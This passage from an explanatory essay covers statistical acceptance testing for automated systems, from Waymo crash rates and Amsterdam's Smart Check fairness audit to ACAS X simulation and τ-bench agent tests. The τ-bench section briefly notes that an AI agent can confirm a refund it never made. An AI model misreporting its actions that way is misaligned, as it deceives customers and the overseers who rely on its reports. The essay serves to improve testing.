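The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while its cars had about three. The upper end of a 95% interval for three crashes is still fewer than nine. Far fewer miles are enough for crashes of all kinds. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) used about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06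 for human drivers.

A small mileage total provides almost no evidence about a fleet's death rate. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. A fleet with the average death rate of human drivers would drive 10 million miles without a death about 90% of the time.

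The formula also assumes that every mile tests the same system, but developers keep changing theirs. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), makes this point about Waymo's older miles. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine versions when they study safety equipment, and that most of its miles are recent. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating what the service has done so far, but the combined miles are weaker evidence about next month's software. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version, and would have to leave that version unchanged throughout.

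Miles driven on one kind of road are also weak evidence of how a car will perform on another. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets. Sataua reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. Nobody was hurt, but no number of miles on city streets would have tested how the cars handle such closures.

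Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thinks that the calculation should measure how much the driving adds to the evidence a company already has, since no company puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. As an invented example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10,000 uses and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that it is the worse system falls from 10% to about 4%. If they had started with even odds, the same trials would leave a 29% chance. Earlier evidence can therefore replace thousands of trials, but only if the engineers were right to be 90% sure, and the people who supply that figure usually work for the developer.

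### Testing again until the system passes

A developer whose system fails can test it again. Suppose the system's true sensitivity is exactly the value the test is meant to rule out, so it has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Its chance of passing at least once is about 22% in ten independent tests (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and about 40% in 20. Someone who sees only the final result will think the chance of a false pass was 2.5%. Checking the results after every hundred cases and stopping at the first pass also raises the chance of a false pass, which is one reason the IDx-DR team did no analyses partway through its trial.

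A criterion can permit repeated tests if it makes each one stricter, as with testing on several measures. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 2.5% over ten tests, the IDx-DR team would have needed about 250 people with the disease per test instead of 149. The EU's functional test for drowsiness warnings allows two repeats without this adjustment, so a system that worked only half the time would pass 87.5% of the time.

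A developer who finds and fixes the cause of a failure has a better system, which deserves another test on fresh cases. The developer should disclose how many attempts came before, including those on earlier versions. A pass on the second attempt after a major repair is much more convincing than a pass on the tenth after a few changes to the wording of a prompt.

### Test items that resemble one another

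All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. In the IDx-DR trial, each person counted once, although the system analyzed four photographs covering both eyes. Counting each eye separately would have doubled the apparent sample size but not the information, because people with the disease in one eye often have it in the other.

Tests of language models are especially prone to this problem, because it is easy to write one question and then have a computer produce nine variations. A model that gets the original wrong will probably get several of the variations wrong too. If the items come in families of m and the correlation between results within a family is r, the test is worth

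number of items / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent items. For 1,000 prompts in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. If the correlation were 1, the variations would add nothing and the test would be worth 100 items, one for each family.

Whether testers treat the prompts as independent can change the outcome of a test. Suppose a model answers 90% of the 1,000 prompts correctly, and the criterion requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 87%. If the testers treat the prompts as independent, the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9% and the model passes. If they account for the dependence between prompts and use an effective sample of 270, the interval runs from 86.4% to 93.6% and the model fails.

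Writing more variations hardly helps. With 100 variations in each of the 100 families, the test would have 10,000 prompts but would give only about as much information as 326 independent ones. A thousand unrelated questions would give about three times as much. Running each prompt several times also hardly helps, because it measures how consistent the model is on that prompt but gives little information about untried prompts.

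Testers can allow for the correlation within families without knowing its size. They can score each family by the share of its ten prompts that the model answered correctly, treat the 100 family scores as the sample, and calculate the interval from their spread. Recognising the families is harder, since two questions by different authors may have been adapted from the same textbook problem.

Related test items also weaken the evidence from a run without failures, by an amount that depends on how failures cluster. For example, 3,000 prompts built from 30 templates could all miss the one topic on which a model is dangerous.

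### Looking where failures are likely

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so testers can concentrate on the situations where they expect failures. Suppose that 1% of the conversations people have with a chatbot include a question about the dose of a medicine. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about 30 such questions. If the testers instead ask 3,000 independent, representative dose questions and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Dangerous answers about doses would then occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. Testers would need about 300,000 random conversations to show the same thing.

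The saving depends on knowing how common dose questions are. If they make up 5% of conversations instead of 1%, the same test supports only a limit of 1 in 20,000. Wiesbrock proposes that testers write down such shares for all the operating conditions a system is meant to handle. The example is an automatic train, with probabilities for weather, signals and obstacles on the track. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions, weight the results of tests they have already run, and calculate how many cases they need for a given limit and level of confidence.

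This makes the assumptions visible, so a railway engineer can object that the model's probability of fog in the valley is too low. But a situation that nobody thought to include has a probability of zero in the model, so the testers will never draw it.

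## Setting limits for separate groups of people

A test that draws cases in realistic proportions includes few people from any small group, so a system can perform badly on such a group and still pass. Suppose that 5% of the melanomas in the mole system's test are on dark skin. If the system catches 92% of the melanomas on lighter skin and 52% of those on dark skin, its overall sensitivity is 90%. This is well above the 85% limit, even though the system misses nearly half of the melanomas on dark skin. A larger test with the same criterion would only make the estimate of overall sensitivity more precise.

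The criterion can set a minimum for every group, limit the gap between groups, or do both. This system would fail a minimum of 85% for each group. A system that catches 99% of melanomas on lighter skin and 86% on dark skin would meet that minimum, but would fail if the gap were limited to five percentage points. A system that catches 60% and 58% would meet the limit on the gap. A developer could also meet that limit by making the results worse for the group that now has better ones.

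For a medical tool, the minimum performance for each group matters more than the gap between groups, because a patient whose melanoma is missed gains nothing if the system misses other people's melanomas too. The gap matters more when a public authority uses a system to decide whom to investigate, because the state owes people equal treatment.

### How samples shrink when groups combine

If a mole-checking system has a true sensitivity of 90%, testers need about 360 melanomas for an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 85%. If the 85% minimum applies to each group separately, they need that many from every group. Two sexes, three age bands and two origins make 12 combined groups, which requires about 4,300 melanomas if the testers can recruit equal numbers from each. If they take patients as they come, and the smallest group supplies 2% of the melanomas, they need 18,000.

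Even then, a system that is equally good for everyone has only about a 7% chance of passing in all 12 groups (0.8¹²). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 700 melanomas per group. A limit on the gap between groups also requires many cases. To show that sensitivity differs by less than five percentage points between just two groups, testers need about 760 melanomas from each, even if the system works equally well for both.

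The buyer can reduce the number of cases needed by setting two levels of proof. It can require proof of 85% sensitivity in a few large groups named in advance, and proof only that sensitivity is above 75% in the smaller ones, which takes about 55 melanomas per group. The lower limit would catch a sensitivity of 52% on dark skin, but a pass would not show that the system reaches 85% there.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

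In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers did this by hand, passing suspicious applications to investigators who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). During an investigation, applicants might have to wait for money they needed.

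The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, whose investigative journalists obtained the city's code and documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Its developers trained a model on past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender and nationality, but knew other facts could correlate with them.

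The city measured bias by comparing how many people the model wrongly flagged in each group, as a share of everyone in that group. It chose this measure because it wanted the burden of unjustified investigations to fall equally on all groups.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which developers seldom do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

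The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and a justified investigation. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

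The developers did not try to correct any other bias. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had never checked whether applicants had children, so it learned about that gap from the journalists. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against such women in certain postcodes.

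In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, reversing the earlier bias. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

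Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, has a more favourable account. In it, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the investigations is better supported, because they published their figures and the platform's account includes none. Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation for a 22% difference.

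The pilot was far too small to check de Zwart's concern about combined groups. If half of the applicants were women, 40% had a migration background and 30% were under 30, only about 96 people would belong to all three groups. If the model wrongly flagged 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong flags would run from about 8% to 23%.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

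### Which criteria Amsterdam had fixed beforehand

Before the pilot, the city had chosen how to measure bias, and the developers knew that the project would end if they could not correct it. But the city's published accounts contain no acceptance limit. Openresearch.amsterdam lists four goals for the pilot, none with a number attached: to detect unlawful applications more effectively, reduce false positives, reduce bias and make decisions more transparent. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, the city promised to determine after the pilot "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens".

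The city had forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million, but it did not make release depend on the forecast. The model's cut-off of 0.56 was not an acceptance limit either. The developers may have agreed on numerical limits among themselves, but none of these accounts mentions any.

Amsterdam had set such a limit for another model, which helps staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. In a series of blog posts, the city's data scientists compared how often that model flagged addresses without an illegal rental, and accepted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 for any two groups. They also averaged the results across groups, which can hide a failure just as an overall pass can. If nine groups are 0.05 away from equality and a tenth is 0.6 away, the average is only about 0.1.

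If the city had applied the same range to its measure for Smart Check, the first model would have failed on nationality, with a ratio of about 1.3 for citizenship and almost 2 for non-Western nationality. The ratio of 1.22 between women and men in the pilot would have passed. People can reasonably disagree about whether a 22% difference is tolerable, but they can settle that much more easily before anyone knows which group it will disadvantage.

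The alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. No test can provide that certainty. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of 800 women and 15% of 800 men, the result would have been compatible with a true difference of 3.5 percentage points in either direction. In Gemeente Amsterdam's letter *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (October 2023), the city executive accepted its auditors' advice to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to seek, and planned that discussion for 2024, after the pilot.

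The aim of doing better than caseworkers was hard to test because, as Lighthouse Reports found, the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications. Both accounts can be true because, according to the Algorithm Register, an employee checked the label that the model had already given, so the review was not an independent judgement by a caseworker.

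The pilot did not compare the model with caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the model may have been more or less biased than they were. When the city stopped the project, it went back to a process with known biases in the same direction. It could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone, which would have given a rough comparison of both bias and effectiveness.

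### Why fairness measures conflict

With a different measure of bias, the city could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
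| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures in the table imply that the base rate, the share of people who deserve investigation, is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others.

The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the system's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and PPV its precision (its positive predictive value). In a group of N people, pN deserve investigation, and the system correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Since correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not deserve investigation gives the false positive rate:

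FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A system can have the same precision in two groups, meaning a flag is equally reliable in both, and the same sensitivity, meaning it catches the same share of real cases. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must then differ too, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. For example, with a precision of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.7, base rates of 20% and 10% give false positive rates of 11.7% and 5.2%. An innocent person in the first group is then more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in the second.

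The developer can equalise the false positive rates, but then either precision or sensitivity will differ between the groups. If it wrongly flags more people in the second group until the rate there is also 11.7%, precision in that group falls to 40%. If it instead flags fewer people in the first group to match the second group's rate, and keeps precision at 60%, sensitivity in the first group falls to 31%.

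A better model can bring the measures closer together, even though they cannot all be equal. If the precision in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 1.9% and 0.9%, and the gap between them would shrink from 6.5 points to about one. The formula therefore does not imply the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That did happen when Amsterdam reweighted its data and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

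Amsterdam's own measure can hide a difference between groups because it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people who deserve investigation. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, a model that wrongly flagged 14% of each group would look perfectly fair. But it would be flagging 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation, and only 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not deserve it.

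The base rates may be wrong too, because they depend on what caseworkers and investigators decided. If they examined non-Dutch applicants more closely, they would have found more errors in that group. The medical bills in the health-cost study had a similar flaw, since they recorded only illness that somebody had treated. No formula can correct for that, but the city could have had a second team check a random sample of applications without seeing the applicants' names or nationalities.

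A criterion that demands equality on every measure is therefore usually impossible to meet. *The Fairness Handbook* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2022), Amsterdam's guidance for its developers, bases the choice of measure on what the system does to people. Developers look at the people it wrongly selects if it penalises them, as an investigation does, and at the people it wrongly leaves out if it helps them, as a subsidy does. Results on the other measures are still worth publishing, so that people who would have chosen a different measure can see them.

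### The four-fifths rule and New York's hiring audits

A developer can also avoid the choice by adopting a ready-made limit. The best known is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which compares the share of applicants that an employer selects from each group. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, below the limit of 0.8. The Amsterdam handbook treats such a result as discrimination, but in American practice it is closer to a warning sign, because the employer can still defend the selection method by showing that it is relevant to the job.

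New York City uses the same kind of ratio. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a bias audit for any AI tool they use to screen people. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and does the same for combinations of sex and race. The employer must publish the results. The law sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.5 does not in itself oblige the employer to stop using the tool.

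These ratios compare how often each group is selected, so they do not measure errors. A tool that picks the best men but picks women at random would pass if it selected the same share of each. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92. This passes easily, even though the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

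In small samples, whether a tool passes the rule depends mostly on chance. If 50 men and 50 women apply and each person has a 30% chance of selection, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 more than 40% of the time, even though the tool treats everyone alike. In very large samples, a ratio of 0.82 passes even when the difference is clearly not due to chance.

A system that makes no mistakes can also fail the four-fifths rule. If 20% of one group and 10% of another deserve investigation, a perfect system flags members of the first group twice as often. For reasons like these, Openresearch.amsterdam's handbook recommends setting a limit for each use instead of relying on the rule.

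There is still a good case for a simple common rule. The rule doesn't require knowing which flags were correct, so it can be applied before any investigation has finished and doesn't depend on caseworkers' judgements, which may be biased. An applicant can understand it without knowing what precision means. Because all developers have to report the same ratio, they also cannot choose the fairness measure on which their own system does best.

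The Netherlands now has a voluntary guideline of this kind for profiling algorithms in government, including simple ones that the AI Act does not cover. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) describes the guideline, which 35 organisations spent more than a year preparing. If 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of the people an algorithm selects should have one too. An organisation that finds a significant deviation has to justify it or revise its approach.

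It seems right to use a simple rule to make the organisation explain any large difference in selection rates between groups. An acceptable explanation might be that the base rates really do differ. The rule does not replace a limit on wrong flags, because an algorithm can select every group in proportion and still pick the wrong people to investigate in one of them.

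## Using simulation to test systems that make decisions

Testers can try the mole system or Smart Check on stored cases because its answer to one case does not change the next, but the actions of a system such as an automated car affect the situations it faces afterwards. If the car is travelling at 30 mph and brakes a second too late, the pedestrian ahead is 13 metres closer, and the car has to handle a situation that a better driver would have avoided. No collection of pictures labelled "brake" or "keep going" can include every situation that a car might reach.

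AI agents have the same problem. Huo and colleagues point out that when an agent misreads an instruction in its first step, the error may show up only much later, and that fixing a problem in a software project often takes more than 40 steps.

Testing in the real world is slow because the worst situations are rare, and many of them are too dangerous to stage. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of a collision warning system in 279 scripted encounters. The engineers could use only encounters in which the planes stayed safely apart, but in a simulator they can also test ones that end in a collision.

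### How a simulation test works

1. Define the operating conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather the system is meant for.
2. Build scenarios that can occur in those conditions, or draw them from a statistical model.
3. Run the system in a loop with simulated surroundings that respond to what it does.
4. Score each outcome by its severity.
5. Put the reference performance, such as a model of a human driver, through the same scenarios.
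6. Apply the acceptance limit.

Suppose a developer wants to test an automated car for city streets with a 30 mph limit. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The simulator works out what the car's sensors would detect and passes this to the driving software. The software sends back steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car and the pedestrian accordingly. This repeats many times a second until the car stops, passes the pedestrian or hits them.

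A vehicle travelling at speed v that starts braking after t seconds, with deceleration a, needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. If a pedestrian is d metres away and d is less than this stopping distance, the vehicle hits them at √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), or at full speed if it has not yet begun to brake. The table compares a car that reacts in half a second with a modelled driver who takes a full second. Both brake at 7 metres per second squared.

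| Distance to pedestrian | Automated car | Modelled driver |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | stops in time | stops in time |
| 20 metres | stops in time | hits at 21 mph |
| 12 metres | hits at 23 mph | hits at 30 mph |

The number of collisions differs only in the scenario at 20 metres. If all the scenarios were as easy as the one at 30 metres, a much worse car would also match the driver. At 12 metres both vehicles hit the pedestrian, but the car is moving more slowly when it does. A count of collisions would not show this, so testers also estimate the probability of serious injury from the impact speed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses another graded measure, the shortest time to collision during a run, which also distinguishes a near miss from a pass with a comfortable margin.

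The developer could then require the system to have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the modelled driver across all the pedestrian scenarios. A pass would mean little without evidence that the simulator's results match reality for this purpose, which is called simulation credibility.

### Replayed, altered and generated scenarios

In a plain replay, new software receives the sensor data from a real drive. Waymo (2020) uses large-scale playback of its driving logs to estimate how a new version would perform. The data are realistic and the company already has them, but the recorded road users cannot react to the new software. If it drives more slowly than the recorded car, the vehicle behind may hit it in the simulation, though a real driver would have slowed down.

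An altered replay changes something in a recording to answer a "what if?" question. Waymo's test drivers take over when they think the car is about to make a mistake, so the recording doesn't show whether there would have been an accident. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and published the predicted collisions alongside the real ones. These predictions depend on assumptions about what other road users would have done.

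Engineers can also alter a recording to make the recorded situation more dangerous. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo's staff drive vehicles near one another, but at a safe distance, on a test track. Engineers then change the positions or speeds in the recording so the vehicles are on course to collide.

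Generated scenarios do not need a recording. Waymo uses them for high-speed crashes and for places it cannot reproduce on its track, such as light rail crossings. They give testers the most freedom, but the simulator must also generate the sensor data. If those data are too clean, the car will detect a pedestrian sooner in the simulator than it would on a wet street.

### Why rare failures take so many runs

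The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios as often as they occur in reality and count the failures. If the failure probability is p and testers do n runs, they can expect np failures, and luck will typically move the count by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

√(np)/(np) = 1/√(np).

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of failures, np, has to be 100. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, this would keep one computer busy for 32 years, or a thousand computers for 12 days. Greater precision takes many more runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a relative error of 1% takes 10 million runs even for an event with a probability of one in a thousand.

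Three million runs without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, but not how far below.

### Running the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality, and then give each one less weight. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is the probability with which the testers draw it, the estimated failure rate is

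(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if a run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000 another car cuts in sharply, and that the automated car hits one in 1,000 of these. If it never fails otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million. Testers who make half of their runs sharp cut-ins are running them 500 times too often, so each collision counts as 1/500. In 200,000 runs they can expect 100,000 cut-ins and 100 collisions, which gives

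100 × (1/500)/200,000 = 1 in a million.

They get the same precision as before with a 500th of the runs.

The saving depends on the testers knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves an overturned lorry, and the car hits half of these lorries. The true failure rate is then six in a million. The 100,000 runs without a cut-in will include about one overturned lorry, so there is a 61% chance that the car hits none. If it hits none, the estimate will stay at about one in a million, with an apparent error of only 10%. If it hits one, that collision counts double, because ordinary traffic makes up only half of the runs, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in a million. The estimates are right on average, but most of them will be far too low.

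If testers never sample scenarios with overturned lorries, they will miss any failures that occur in those scenarios, however many runs they do. Katz and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the sampling over several rounds, based on earlier results. This can save testers from guessing which scenarios are dangerous, but if the early rounds produce only cut-in collisions, the method will sample cut-ins even more. Reserving some runs for ordinary traffic and for situations in which nobody expects trouble is therefore worthwhile.

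### ACAS X and the risk ratio

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Its designers wrote the rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the designers set penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Nobody can check such a table by reading it, so the case for ACAS X relied heavily on simulation.

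To build the scenarios, researchers took nine months of radar data covering much of the United States and fitted a statistical model of how aircraft move near one another. The model can generate millions of new encounters with realistic combinations of speed, height and turns. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that runs in one-second steps. At each step, the sensors measure where the other aircraft is, the system chooses its advice, the modelled pilot responds, and both aircraft move. The modelled pilot starts to follow the first piece of advice after five seconds.

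A near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, but near collisions are easier to simulate because the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. The main safety measure is

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it.

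Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, ran TCAS and ACAS X through the same simulated encounters. The risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for an early version of ACAS X. If 10,000 encounters would end in a near collision without any system, there would be 360 near collisions with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. These totals include near collisions caused by the system's own bad advice, about 162 for TCAS and 81 for ACAS X.

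To be accepted, ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, including how often it disturbed pilots unnecessarily. This requirement mattered because the first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. After nine rounds of changes over 15 months, disruptive alerts were 28% below the TCAS level. Repeatedly tuning a system against the same encounters can fit it to those encounters, so it helped that the team also used a separate model of European airspace.

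The size of the improvement depends on which encounters are simulated. Lee and colleagues report that a later version of ACAS X reduced near collisions by about 20% on a set of 6 million encounters, 17% on a set of 75 million, and 54% on a set of 100,000. A regulator who saw only the results from the smallest set would think the improvement was much larger than it was on the other two. New kinds of aircraft also need new sets. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) includes a set for aircraft that hover, which a model of airliner traffic would hardly cover.

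Lee and colleagues also looked for failures directly, using a search algorithm that earned a reward for steering two simulated aircraft into a near collision, and a larger reward if the pilots' movements were likely. Starting from 100 encounters, it found a near collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other plane. The developers could study each case, but the 18% is not a failure rate, because the algorithm was designed to cause failures. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the algorithm may have missed it.

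The modelled pilot turned out to be a weak point. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) cites data from 20 large American airports in which pilots followed only about 62% of initial advice to climb or descend. Analysts usually allow for this by combining two simulations, one in which both pilots respond and one in which only one does:

P = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one responds),

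where R is the share of advice that pilots follow. If the probability of a near collision were 1% when both respond and 10% when only one does, 62% compliance would raise it from 1% to 4.4%. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. The 2023 study varied the pilots' behaviour in more detail and found that pilots who ignored the advice affected the risk much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X did. An airline might therefore reduce its risk more by training pilots to follow the advice than by buying the newer system.

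### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, compare Waymo's car with a model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger when it arises. They took the model's reaction times from recordings of real drivers. They note that no human always performs at this level, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road.

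To show that the modelled driver is a high standard, they cite a study by Scanlon and colleagues, who reconstructed real fatal crashes and replaced the road user who had to respond with the model. It prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. Unlike a real driver, the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right in each scenario, and only the best result counts.

For the launch of driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with the scenarios it had used in the suburb of Chandler. It removed those with roundabouts, which the new areas lacked, and looked for dangers more common there. Its vehicles had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler, so engineers added scenes such as a person jumping out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and nearly half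 of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

The engineers also checked that the scenarios were neither too easy nor impossible. They varied the modelled driver's reaction time and tested whether its collision rate changed significantly in each group of scenarios. If it did not, they added scenarios, because a group where quick and slow reactions produce similar collision rates can't be used to judge whether the car is good enough.

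Waymo scored each run on whether there was a collision and whether the estimated probability of a serious injury was above a cut-off. The cut-off was 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass, the car had to do at least as well as the modelled driver on both scores in each of the 35 groups, across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed all 74 comparisons.

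This is a demanding criterion, but it allows failures within a group. If the car avoided 20 collisions that the modelled driver had, but had 12 that the modelled driver avoided, it would pass that group with eight fewer collisions. A family injured in one of those 12 crashes could fairly say that an attentive driver would have avoided it. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the car to win every scenario, partly because the modelled driver is free to choose its manoeuvre. That seems reasonable, but somebody should still check those 12 crashes for a common cause.

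The paper does not include the group scores or the exact reaction times, so outsiders cannot judge by how much the car passed. Waymo can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing those reaction times, and it used a modelled driver with faster reactions for the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. In a more recent description of the test, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) write that the minimum passing score varies between groups. They do not give those minimums, so a reader cannot tell whether the car can now pass in some groups while doing worse than the modelled driver.

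Unlike the ACAS X encounters, Waymo's scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. The test can show that the car handles surprises about as well as an attentive driver, but it cannot be used to predict how many crashes a fleet will have. Waymo estimates the number of crashes separately, as one of several other conditions for release.

Safer behaviour can also score worse on the test. In one group, the previous version of the software had braked lightly and passed close to a pedestrian. The new version braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. The engineers kept it because it still met the criterion and they judged hard braking to be more cautious than a near miss. They may well have been right, but they made that judgement after seeing the results.

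To look for gaps in its scenarios, Waymo's team reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which the test driver had taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. A developer without a large fleet of test cars would not have had this list and would probably have missed many of these cases.

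### AI agents in simulated workplaces

Developers now test AI agents in similar loops, with simulated customers in place of simulated traffic. One widely used test, τ-bench, has an agent handle customer service for an airline or an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model plays a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent has a database, company rules, and tools for looking up and changing bookings. The shop alone has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records, according to *CAST* (2026).

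The simulated shop has 115 tasks and the simulated airline has 50. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. This is a better test than having someone read the conversation, because an agent can confirm a refund it never made.

A score of this kind treats all failures alike, though. An agent that fails to change an address and one that cancels a stranger's flight both get zero. And if the right response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing may pass because the database is still in the correct state. As in the driving tests, a company choosing an agent could score failures by how much harm they would do, and have its own staff handle the same simulated customers for comparison.

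### Success on every attempt

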